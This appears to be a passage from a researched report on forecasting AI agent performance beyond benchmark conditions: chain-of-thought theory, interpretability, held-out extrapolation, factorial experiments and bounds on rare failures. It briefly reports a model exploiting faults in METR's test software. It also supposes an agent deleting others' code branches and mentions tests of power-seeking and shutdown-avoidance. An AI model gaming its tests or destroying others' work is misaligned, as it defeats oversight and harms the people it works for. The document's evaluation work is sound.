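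The formalism is more useful as a guide to fair comparisons and bookkeeping. Suppose a note takes 200,000 tokens to write and 2,000 to read on every job, and saves 12,000 tokens of work per job. The net saving is 10,000 tokens per job, which recovers the tokens spent writing the note after 20 jobs. If a smaller share of jobs benefits from the note over time, reading it may eventually use more tokens than it saves. The calculation is correct if the saving is known, but the experiments on memory showed that the benefit of notes can disappear as updates accumulate, and the formalism does not predict when this will happen.

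*A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (Momennejad and Raileanu, 2026) takes a similar approach to composition, defining a set of basic operations and rules for combining them, and studying all the solutions these combinations can produce. But a system may contain every operation a solution needs and still rarely combine them correctly.

### What written reasoning makes possible

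Computer scientists have proved a good deal about what extra reasoning steps let a model do. A transformer that has to answer immediately passes its input through the same fixed number of layers whether the input is ten tokens long or ten thousand. Writing out intermediate steps, known as *chain of thought*, removes this restriction, because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next.

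A ball starts under one of five cups, and a list gives n swaps of the cups. The problem is to find where the ball ends up. Someone who writes down where it is after each swap can solve this in n easy steps. Computer scientists widely believe that no method with a fixed number of stages and a reasonable number of parts can solve the problem for every n, although nobody has proved this.

The table shows what transformers can compute with different numbers of steps on inputs of length n. It combines results from Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) with two statements about transformers with no steps and with unlimited steps from an overview, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) also summarises the result for polynomially many steps.

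| Reasoning steps | What transformers can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Essentially only problems in TC⁰, which circuits of a fixed depth can solve |
| About log n | Only problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n |
| About n | Every problem that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can solve in one reading, such as the cups |
| Any polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the class P, the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |
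| Unlimited | Anything that a computer can compute |

These results come from comparing transformers with a *Turing machine*, the standard mathematical model of a computer. If a Turing machine can solve a problem in r steps, where r is at least n, some transformer can solve it with about r reasoning steps. Conversely, a Turing machine can simulate r reasoning steps in roughly r² steps, because each new token may depend on all the earlier ones.

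Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, prove that even a small increase in the growth of the budget makes more problems solvable. If CoT(r) is the class of problems that transformers can solve with about r steps, then for every ε above zero

CoT(r) ⊊ CoT(r^(1+ε))

The symbol means that the second class contains everything in the first and something more. The result requires r to be at least n and to grow in a reasonably regular way.

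The proof starts from a classical theorem that a Turing machine can solve more problems when it has sufficiently more time. Translating between the two kinds of machine loses some precision, so at first this shows only that r⁹ steps are better than r. To narrow the gap, Le and colleagues suppose that r^(1+ε) steps are no better than r. They then add meaningless symbols to the end of each input, which makes the same number of steps smaller relative to the input's length. This lets them show that r^(1+2ε) steps would be no better than r^(1+ε) either. Repeating the argument would eventually show that r⁹ steps are no better than r, which contradicts the first result.

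The theorem does not imply that the company's agent can fix more bugs with 50 million tokens than with 1 million. It ignores constant factors, so multiplying every budget by 50 counts as no increase. It also concerns how budgets grow as inputs become longer and longer, while the company's bugs have a limited length.

A more basic difficulty is that these results concern the best possible weights, which training may never find. A proof that some transformer can solve a problem in n steps shows only that suitable weights exist. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their positive results therefore do not imply that a transformer can learn to use its steps well. The limits they prove do apply to every trained model of the kind they study, because those limits hold for all possible weights.

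In theory, extra reasoning steps never reduce what a transformer can do, because suitable weights could make it ignore them. But Claude Opus 4 was less accurate at counting two fruits when it reasoned for longer. A transformer can easily do this task, and the errors came from what this model had learned to do with the extra steps.

The limits support a rough forecast. On problems with many dependent steps, a model that has to answer at once should fail beyond some length, and the same kind of model should get further if it can write out its reasoning. The running-total experiment is consistent with this, since DeepSeek's reasoning model carried out far more steps in one turn than the version that answered at once. But no theorem gives the number of steps either would manage. The proofs also assume idealised transformers, for example ones whose numerical precision grows with the length of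 the text.

### Predicting behaviour from a network's internals

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of the computations inside a trained network. Because it examines a model's actual weights, it might show what the model will do under untested conditions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), a study of Claude 3 Sonnet, describes the hope that interpretability could be a "test set for safety", showing whether a model that behaves well in training will also behave well in use. This would require the analysis to remain correct on unfamiliar inputs.

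Some early results were encouraging. The researchers used only text to identify internal patterns that correspond to particular concepts, but many of these patterns also responded to images of the same things. A pattern for security vulnerabilities responded both to discussion of them and to code that contained them. The researchers called these observations very preliminary and warned against inferring much from them.

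Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested the idea directly in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained hundreds of small transformers on simple artificial tasks, chosen so that more than one rule gave perfect answers on data like the training examples. For example, a network might have to recognise correctly nested brackets when every training example with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets is also correctly nested. The network could get a perfect score by either counting the brackets or checking the nesting, so the score fits both rules, just as the observed emeralds fit both "green" and "grue". The two rules give different answers only on a new kind of input, such as ")(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but is not correctly nested.

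Li and colleagues then looked at the networks' *attention patterns*, which record how strongly each position in the text draws on the others. Using only patterns from familiar data, they successfully predicted which rule each network would follow on the new data. Two networks with identical scores can therefore have internal differences that predict how they will behave elsewhere.

The researchers also disabled the parts of the network that produced these patterns, to test whether the patterns caused the behaviour. If a pattern carried out the rule it predicted, removing it should have weakened the rule, but some patterns turned out to suppress it. Similarly, a warehouse with many sprinklers may have a higher risk of fire because it stores flammable goods, but removing the sprinklers would increase the risk.

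The prediction is a regularity and not yet a theory, because it links an internal pattern to later behaviour across many networks without a simple causal account of the link. It may fail for a different task or a larger model, and Li and colleagues present it as a proof of concept on small networks. It still improves on regularities in scores, because the scores could not have distinguished these networks.

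Language models are a much harder case. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) says only that it may be possible to predict their behaviour on unfamiliar inputs from their internals, and calls detecting failures to generalise a significant challenge. It suggests looking for input changes that don't alter a model's processing. For example, if renaming a program's variables didn't alter the processing in the company's model, a test on one program would also cover its renamed versions.

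That would help with new bugs, but the company also needs to know what its agent will do after 200 memory updates. Because notes reach the model through its prompt, the company could in principle use Li and colleagues' method to look for an internal pattern after ten updates that predicts which agents will later go wrong. It would first have to run many agents through all 200 updates, and let some of them fail, to learn which pattern to look for.

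## Experiments that test predictions beyond the benchmark's conditions

Even without a theory, the company can test whether a forecasting rule works outside the range of its measurements. It can fit the rule to small tests, record its prediction for a larger one, and then run that test to compare. Researchers have done this for training runs, repeated attempts and token budgets, with mixed results.

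### Holding out the larger values

The basic design has four steps:

1. Measure success at several small values of one quantity, such as the reasoning budget, the number of memory updates or the number of agents, and keep the rest of the protocol fixed.
2. Fit a predictor to those measurements.
3. Record its forecast for a larger value, with an error range.
4. Measure success at the larger value and compare.

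In the first section's example, the agent fixed 70% of bugs with 250,000 tokens, 75% with 500,000 and 80% with 1 million. Three curves fit these results but give different forecasts above 1 million tokens.

| Reasoning budget | Straight line | S-shaped curve | Flat after 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million tokens | 90% | 87% | 80% |
| 16 million tokens | 100% | 92% | 80% |
| 50 million tokens | 108% (impossible) | 95% | 80% |

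A test on 500 bugs has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points when the true rate is near 87%. At 4 million tokens, the company could tell the flat curve from the two rising ones but couldn't reliably tell the rising ones apart. At 16 million tokens, it could distinguish all three. The held-out value should therefore be large enough that the rival forecasts differ by more than the measurement error.

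If the S-shaped curve passes the test at 16 million tokens, the company has to extrapolate only about threefold to reach 50 million, instead of fiftyfold. Success could still drop between 16 million and 50 million tokens. The company could also afford to skip the forecast and test all its bugs at 50 million tokens. The rule becomes more useful when the company replaces the model. If tests at up to 4 million tokens have correctly forecast the result at 50 million for several models in a row, the company has some reason to trust the forecast for the next one.

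Developers more often test a predictor on randomly held-out tasks. Suppose the company fits its three curves to 400 of the bugs and tests them on the other 100, with budgets of up to 1 million tokens. All three curves will pass, because they agree over that range. Even the ADeLe study, which held out whole benchmarks, kept the reasoning budget the same.

The choice of what to hold out can change a result dramatically. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, gave forecasters the first 20% of 682 real training runs and had them predict the rest. They scored each forecaster by its *skill*:

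S = 1 − (error of the forecast / error of repeating the last observed value)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and one no better than repeating the last value has a skill of 0. The researchers calculate skill from the ratio of the forecast's error to the error of repeating the last value, averaged geometrically over many runs. One predictor, trained on past runs, had a skill of 0.79 when it had already seen runs from the same *sweep*, a series in which developers vary a few settings. Without those runs, its skill fell to 0.28, because its error rose from 21% to 72% of the error of repeating the last value. The skill of 0.79 mostly measured how well the predictor could fill gaps between similar runs.

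The same design works for memory, but it takes longer. The company could let ten copies of the agent build up separate notes, test each copy after 10, 25 and 50 jobs, and forecast the results after 200. With only one copy, the forecast's error range would leave out the variation caused by different histories. Such a test would have shown that the straight-line forecast for the grid puzzles was far too high.

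Holding out larger values tests whether a pattern continues up to those values. It does not test what happens beyond them, or when two quantities change together. The method also requires a quantity that can be larger or smaller. The company can use it for the number of agents, but adding a reviewer is a qualitative change, so there are no smaller values to extrapolate from.

### When a forecast has failed

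A forecast is a fair test only if the forecaster can't adjust it after seeing the result. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) reports an experiment on coding agents with token limits. The researchers froze their protocol on 5 August 2026, before collecting the main data. They expected agents to solve a smaller share of tasks under tighter limits. They also expected agents that knew their limit to solve at least as many tasks as agents that didn't, and to waste fewer tokens.

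The researchers named one main comparison in advance, between agents told about a medium limit and agents in a placebo condition. Without such a choice, a researcher who makes 20 independent comparisons has a 64% chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% level, even if nothing has any effect. The study's protocol was not registered externally, so readers must rely on the dated copy in the study's own archive.

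That experiment is also relevant to the company. If the company raises the limit to 50 million tokens and tells the agent, a forecast fitted to tests with an unannounced limit accounts for the higher limit but not for the effect of announcing it.

Suppose the company forecasts 92% success at 16 million tokens, with a 95% range of 88% to 96%, and then measures 84%. The forecast has failed because the result is outside the range. A range of 50% to 100% would have included the result but given the company almost no information, so a forecast should also have to be more accurate than a simple alternative. Here, assuming that success would stay at 80% gives an error of four points, compared with eight for the S-shaped curve.

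Correct 95% ranges should miss one time in 20, so one miss is not enough to reject a forecasting method. If five out of 20 independent forecasts miss, the ranges are almost certainly too narrow, because correct ranges would produce five or more misses only about 0.3% of the time. The company also has to say whether it is forecasting the average result or the results on particular bugs.

Some published extrapolations are only partly forecasts. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) fitted most of a formula to models with up to 32 billion weights and extended it to a model with 72 billion. The formula matched the larger model's results reasonably well, but the researchers had used those same results to set two of its parameters. The experiment therefore tests whether the curve has the right shape, but doesn't show whether anyone could have predicted the larger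 model's results beforehand.

A forecast can also be wrong because someone changed the test. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) examined eight cybersecurity benchmarks and found that a single technical choice could change a model's score by more than 80 percentage points. In one case, the software cut off a model's output at the first line break, before the model had written any answer. Removing that rule and giving the model room to finish its reasoning raised its score by 85.9 points.

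The company should therefore record the full protocol with its forecast and decide in advance which changes would void the forecast. Otherwise it could blame any forecasting error on the protocol. It should also check why runs ended before it treats a flat curve as the agent's limit, since McFadyen and colleagues warn that time limits and caps on turns can produce an apparent plateau.

### How accurate forecasts from cheap runs have been

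Forecasts of larger training runs have been among the most accurate. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their formula to smaller models and forecast the benchmark accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation, with an average error below three percentage points. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) describes a *back-test*, in which researchers use data that excludes a known result to forecast that result. The forecasts became reliable once the largest run in the fit had used at least about 1/300 to 1/100 of the target's computation. Both studies test whether a training trend continues under the same benchmark conditions.

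Accuracy in the 682 training runs depended greatly on what was being forecast. The table gives the skill of GPT-5.6 Sol and of the best method that only extended the curve. In the first four rows, GPT-5.6 Sol also received each run's settings, description and code. *Reinforcement learning* is training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. The last row comes from a separate set of runs, in which AI agents tried to improve their score on a research task. For that row, GPT-5.6 Sol received only the curve. Adding the task description and settings raised its error by 27%.

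| What the forecaster predicted | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best curve-fitting method |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in initial training | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Loss in later fine-tuning | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning, mostly rewards | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Runs that members of the public had uploaded | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Progress of one research agent | −0.11 | −0.08 |

Smooth loss curves are fairly easy to extend. Reward curves are harder because they are noisier and public runs often have few recorded measurements. For a single research agent, no method predicted better than assuming the agent would make no further progress. An agent's best score often stays the same for a long time and then jumps, and the models forecast gains that never came. This row is closest to the company's situation, in which one agent works on one bug for a long time.

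Groups of agents were more predictable than individual agents. When Zhao and colleagues showed GPT-5.6 Sol the first 20% of every run on a task, its skill in forecasting the median final score was 0.33, the same as that of a simple statistical method. It beat the other methods at ranking tasks by how much the agents would still improve, with a rank correlation of 0.72 against 0.54 for the best alternative. The company might therefore be able to tell which types of bug to give more tokens, even if it can't tell whether a particular run will succeed.

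Failures were harder to predict. The researchers compared 100 training runs that broke down with 200 similar healthy ones. When 2% of the planned run remained before the breakdown, the best language models ranked a failing run above a healthy one 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With 10% remaining, they managed only 61 to 67%. If the monitors could raise a false alarm on one healthy run in five, the best caught 41% of failures. (One other monitor did better, but it used the criterion by which the researchers had labelled many of the failures.)

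Success over repeated attempts is easier to predict, because probability theory gives the form of the curve relating success to the number of attempts. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, used records of 10,000 attempts at each of more than 100 problems. From a small sample, they forecast the share of problems a model would solve at least once in up to 1,000 attempts, then checked the forecast against the full records.

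The usual way to predict how many problems a model will solve given many attempts is to plot the logarithm of its success rate against the logarithm of the number of attempts, then extend a straight line through the results. Suppose a model's chances of solving different problems are spread evenly between 0 and 1. It solves half of them in one attempt, two-thirds in two, and k/(k + 1) in k attempts, so it solves 98% in 50. A line through the first two results on the logarithmic plot predicts 254% for 50 attempts. Kazdan and colleagues found that this method often predicted rates above 100% on real data as well.

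They instead assume that the chances follow a *beta distribution*, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. They fit it directly to the counts of successes and failures, which gives

pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function. With α and β both equal to 1, this reduces to k/(k + 1). They also spend more of the sample on the hardest problems, since those determine how the curve ends. Across the models and datasets in their main comparison, the forecasts came closer to the real results than those of earlier methods.

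The method still forecasts too much success when some problems are impossible, because it models them as merely difficult until the data include many failed attempts at them. It also assumes that every attempt starts fresh with the same chance of success. That assumption fits 50 separate attempts of 1 million tokens each, but not one long attempt in which the agent reads its test results and changes its approach, or an agent that learns from notes.

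*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks in long attempts of 100,000 to 100 million tokens, a range that includes the company's planned budget. It rated the quality of the solutions using *Elo ratings*, the scale used for chess players. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one of winning a comparison.

Independent attempts can serve as a standard for comparison on this scale. Suppose one group contains ten times as many attempts as another, and the best solution from each group competes. Every attempt is equally likely to be the best overall, so the larger group wins 10 times out of 11. That win rate corresponds to a 400-point lead, so independent attempts gain 400 points with each tenfold increase in budget.

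Several agent systems gained more than this at small budgets, presumably because they could build on their earlier work. The gains shrank as the budget grew, and at the largest budgets every system's average gain across the benchmarks was below 400 points per tenfold increase. The solutions were still improving, but a straight line fitted to the small budgets would have overestimated the later gains. For example, if a system gained 600 points between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, the line would predict another 1,200 points by 100 million. If the next two tenfold increases added 400 and 300 points, the actual gain would be 700.

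Even the number of tokens an agent will use is hard to forecast. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) predicted the cost of a coding task from four other tasks, with a median error of 161%. A single trial run on the new task, which cost 11 cents, reduced the median error to 36%, and ten trial runs reduced it to 25%. These cost forecasts don't show whether the agent will succeed.

### Testing components in combination

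The simplest way to test several changes is to make each one alone and measure its effect against the same baseline. A *factorial experiment* instead tests every combination of changes, so it can also measure an *interaction*, in which the effect of changing one component depends on another.

Lukassen, Weisser and colleagues (2026), in *CAFE*, present software for designing and analysing such experiments. They tried it on a system that answers questions using Wikipedia, and varied three things. The system had no retrieval of passages, plain retrieval, or retrieval followed by reranking, it used one of three models, and it had a dummy final step switched on or off. This made 18 combinations. Each answered the same 50 questions, and a separate model scored the answers as 0 (wrong), 1 (partly right) or 2 (right). Four of the average scores form a two-by-two table:

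| Model | No retrieval | Retrieval with reranking |
|---|---|---|
| Small (Gemma 3, 4 billion weights) | 0.36 | 1.59 |
| Large (GPT-OSS, 120 billion weights) | 1.13 | 1.78 |

Someone who starts with the small model and no retrieval, and changes one thing at a time, sees three of these four numbers. The larger model adds 0.77 and retrieval adds 1.23. If the two effects simply added up, the large model with retrieval would score 0.36 + 0.77 + 1.23 = 2.36, on a scale that ends at 2. It actually scored 1.78. The interaction is the difference:

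1.78 − 1.59 − 1.13 + 0.36 = −0.58

The likely reason is that a small model can often find the answer when given the right passage, so a larger model's extra knowledge matters less. A team that upgraded its model because of the 0.77-point gain seen without retrieval would gain only 0.19 points if its system already used retrieval.

Part of the interaction could be due to the scoring limit, since an answer can't score more than 2. But an analysis that treated the scores as ordered categories also found that the larger model mattered more without retrieval. The dummy step had no detectable effect, as expected. The estimated probability of such an interaction arising by chance was 0.002, but the software warned that this estimate might be unstable, so the averages are better evidence.

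The company can combine its three changes in eight ways, with 1 million or 50 million tokens, no notes or 200 notes, and no reviewer or one. From the eight success rates it can estimate the overall average, three separate effects, three interactions between pairs and one interaction among all three. Testing only a carefully chosen half of the combinations would save money, but the estimate of each separate effect would include the interaction between the other two changes. With ten components that are either present or absent, a full experiment needs 1,024 combinations.

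Measuring an interaction also requires a larger sample than measuring an average. If each combination is tested on a different set of 500 bugs and the success rate is about 80%, the standard error of an interaction between two changes is about 3.6 percentage points, twice that of a single score. The company could easily miss an interaction of five points. Using the same bugs for every combination should help, because differences in their difficulty largely cancel out.

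To test the effect of memory, the company would need several sets of notes that it built separately, because testing 500 bugs with one set provides little evidence about notes in general. Even then, a factorial experiment tests only whether the effects add up at the chosen settings. It doesn't test whether they would still add up with a different reviewer or 2,000 notes.

### Joining evidence from separate studies

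The company may not find one study that covers everything it wants to know. It might instead multiply the results of two studies, one of how often agents write faulty repairs and another of how often reviewers catch the faults. Reynolds examines when combining results this way is justified.

The second study has to start where the first ended, so the two must match in system, cases, working conditions, outcome and period. Reynolds imagines one study in which a model answers 90% of legal test questions correctly, and another in which lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a product built on such a model. Neither study measures omissions, so the final memos could still be poor. If the product overlooks a decisive case in 20% of requests, and the lawyers check only the citations in the draft, a fifth of the memos will have a serious defect.

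Studies can also match in every respect and still give a wrong answer together. Let B be a system's benchmark result, D the state of its draft (defective or sound) and Z the state of the final work after review. Then

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D, B) × P(D | B)

where the sum runs over the possible states of the draft. A benchmark study can supply P(D | B), the chance of a defective draft given the score. A study of review usually supplies P(Z | D), which is an average over systems. The formula needs P(Z | D, B), the result of review for drafts from systems with that particular score. The two are the same only if the benchmark result adds no information about the success of review once the state of the draft is known.

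In a hypothetical example, two agents each write 1,000 repairs, and the same reviewers check all of them. The reviewers catch 320 of the 400 faulty repairs, or 80%, and never make a correct one faulty.

| | High-scoring agent | Low-scoring agent |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty repairs before review | 100 | 300 |
| Faults that reviewers catch | 30 | 290 |
| Faults that remain | 70 | 10 |
| Forecast from the 80% average | 20 | 60 |

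Reviewers nearly always notice the low-scoring agent's mistakes, which are obvious, but they miss most of the high-scoring agent's, which are fewer and subtler. The forecast is therefore too low by a factor of 3.5 for the high-scoring agent and puts the agents in the wrong order, although both studies are correct and the forecast total of 80 remaining faults is right.

To find the problem, the company would have to calculate the catch rate separately for each agent, because more data of the same kind would not reveal it. It can do this with the existing results if the researchers recorded which agent wrote each repair. If they published only the 80% average, someone has to repeat the review study. Separate studies therefore test each step, but testing the assumption that connects the steps requires following the same repairs from draft to final version.

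### Benchmark forecasts and real work

According to Reynolds, companies advertised legal research tools as free of "hallucinations", or invented content, because the tools drew on trusted legal databases. Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested whether the databases' reliability carried over to the finished products, following a plan they had registered beforehand. Tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on more than 17% of queries, and the Thomson Reuters tool gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. The study didn't measure how many of these errors a lawyer's review would miss.

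Benchmarks for customer-service agents often replace the customer with a language model. Seshadri and colleagues compared these simulated customers with real users in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on the retail tasks of τ-Bench (summarised in Caban, *Measurement Without Validity*, 2026). An agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulations underestimated agents' success with real users on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

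Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, so a simulated benchmark might forecast the average result well but be inaccurate for a company whose customers mostly bring hard problems. The agents also did worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English, and the simulations forecast the agents' results with the former group less accurately. The study tests whether simulated users can stand in for real ones, but its participants were working through benchmark tasks, not making their own purchases.

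The company could run a *randomised trial* on its own software, randomly assigning half of the new bugs to the agent as tested and half to the agent with the higher limit and the reviewer. It could count a repair as successful if it is still in the product a month later and nobody has had to correct it, which a benchmark's automatic tests can't establish. If programmers start sending harder bugs during the trial, both groups will receive them, so the comparison will remain fair.

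With 500 bugs in each group and success rates around 80%, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. If the company used its benchmark to forecast a 12-point gain and the trial shows a gain of three points, the forecast was wrong for real work, even if it was correct for the benchmark.

Notes make such a trial harder, because what the agent learns from one bug affects how it handles the next. The company would have to assign whole copies of the agent at random, each with its own notes and stream of bugs. Ten copies with 100 bugs each would provide much less evidence about memory than 1,000 independent bugs, because the bugs in each stream share one history.

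A successful trial would justify using this agent for this work, at least until the model or the mix of bugs changes. It would not show that benchmark scores predict performance on real work, because the trial includes only one agent with one score. Reynolds makes this point about legal tools, arguing that the test requires giving the same requests to several systems with different benchmark scores. The company would need to give several agents comparable bugs from its own software and see whether those with higher benchmark scores also produce more lasting repairs.

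## How much testing can show about rare failures

Testing an agent on a few hundred bugs is enough to measure its average success rate, but a rare accident, such as the agent deleting a branch of other people's work, may never occur during the test. The company then has to decide how much to trust a record without such accidents.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the agent deletes a branch with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of n runs in a row without a deletion is

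(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 3,000 clean runs, the failure rate could still be 1 in 1,000. At a million runs a day, that would be 1,000 deleted branches a day. The bound means that an agent with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or more would pass such a test at most 5% of the time. It is not an estimate of the true rate, which may be zero.

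The table shows what we could conclude from a larger number of runs without a failure. The last column assumes each run costs $10, the average for AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, in a million runs | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6 in 1,000 | 6,000 | $5,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | $30,000 |
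| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | $3 million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 | $30 million |

A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the company would need about 4,700 runs to support the claim that 3,000 runs without a failure would support.

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody saw in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to check how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. If the company's checks detect only half of all deleted branches, the bound doubles to 6/n. The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for age groups in drug trials. If only 300 of the 3,000 clean runs were on Go programs, the bound for Go is 1 in 100.

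### Why testing cannot reach very low failure rates

Engineers who write software for aircraft and nuclear plants met this problem decades ago. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system whose probability of failure in a 10-hour mission must be at most 10⁻⁹. A system at that limit would fail about once in 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, engineers would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

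Fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement doesn't shorten testing enough. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 over six successive versions, and its logarithm roughly followed a straight line. Butler and Finelli extended the line to the rate that the mission requires, about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. Even if the line held that far, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. The faults that remain late in testing are the ones that rarely cause errors. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

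The other shortcut is to have several teams write the same program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, two will fail together about once in several billion hours. But if they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would still show no joint failure about 92% of the time, and the engineers might take this as proof of independence. In an experiment that ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

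Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask instead what someone should believe after a clean test. If that person starts with no information about the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of at least another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The system therefore has an even chance of running for as long again without failing. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 10,000 is only 1 in 11. Anyone much more confident than this must be relying on something other than the test record.

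These arguments set different limits for different software. Butler and Finelli accept that engineers can confirm very low failure rates in a system that handles few inputs but runs quickly in tests. If the system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing would take only 16 days. The limit depends on how many runs testers can complete compared with how many take place in use. That ratio is low for a popular AI system, because its users can complete 3 million runs in days.

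In a later retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note that faster computers have made much longer tests possible, but that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test software and the program that judges the results can be trusted. GPT-5.6 Sol recently exploited faults in METR's test software, which is a reason to take that doubt seriously.

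### Where further confidence could come from

Littlewood and Strigini (in their 1993 paper) examine four other kinds of evidence.

The most common evidence besides testing is a good record with similar products. If a method of development has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. This estimate also assumes that the next product resembles the earlier ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity for software.

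Engineers can also calculate a system's reliability from the reliability of its parts. This works well for electronic components that wear out, but it requires a correct model of how the parts affect each other. The experiments on AI components showed that such a model is hard to get.

A proof can rule out a failure entirely, but it applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones. The proof may also contain a mistake.

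Finally, developers can change a trusted product in small steps and leave each version in use long enough to build up a track record. Even then, a repair may introduce a new fault, and in some large systems the repairs eventually did as much harm as good. AI products rarely change in small steps. A company that replaces the model in its agent keeps the product's name but changes nearly everything that determines how it behaves.

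Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining such evidence justifies somewhat stronger claims, but that these still fall several orders of magnitude short of the most demanding requirements. They see more promise in designing the surrounding system to rely less on the software. For example, under guidelines for British nuclear plants, assessors could never assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so the plants needed separate safety mechanisms.

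The company can do this with a backup. Suppose the agent deletes a branch in at most 1 run in 1,000, and restoring the branch fails at most 1 time in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, the company permanently loses work in at most 1 run in a million. Two tests of about 3,000 runs each can then roughly replace one test of 3 million runs. Independence is a reasonable assumption if the backup is on a computer the agent can't reach. If the agent has the password to that computer, one mistaken command could delete both copies.

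### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

A test that records only "failed" or "didn't fail" loses information, because some runs that didn't fail may have come close. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these near-failures to forecast what will happen with far more queries than were tested.

They first estimate an *elicitation probability* for each test query, the chance that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour. If a model complies with a request once in 10,000 attempts on average, the elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000, even though someone who asks once will almost certainly see a refusal. The researchers can measure this probability by sampling many answers to the same query. To save computation, they mostly calculate the probability of one specific harmful answer from the probabilities the model assigns to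 each token.

They then rank the queries by elicitation probability and look at the top of the list. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest value indicates how risky a one-in-1,000 query is, and the tenth highest does the same for a one-in-100 query. Next they convert each probability p to a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare such a query is. They fit a straight line to these ten points and extend it to much rarer queries.

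In an invented example, the elicitation probability is 1 in a million (10⁻⁶) for the one-in-100 query and 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) for the one-in-1,000 query. The exponent shrinks by a third when the query becomes ten times as rare, and a straight line in ψ means that it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in rarity. The forecast is then about 1 in 460 for the one-in-10,000 query and 1 in 60 for the one-in-100,000 query. A test that sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have found no harmful answers, yet the worst of 100,000 queries from the same source would probably produce one about once in 60 tries.

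Jones and colleagues use the extended line to forecast the risk of the single worst query, the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, and the chance of at least one harmful answer if every query is asked once. That chance can be high even if no query is very dangerous, because small probabilities add up over many queries.

### How accurate these forecasts were

For the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers forecast risk from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and checked the forecasts against the rest. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

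Over a wider range of tests, forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these misses were small in absolute terms. Underestimates are the more dangerous kind of error, and they made up 34% of the forecasts.

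A simpler method fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the queries. Its estimates were too low 72% of the time and had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Most queries are harmless, and their scores contain little information about the worst queries.

The researchers also asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding being switched off, and varied the instructions that set its role. When no instructions in the test sample had made the bad answer more likely than not, the forecast of its highest probability was off by an average of 0.14. A model's answers to such questions may be a poor guide to how it acts.

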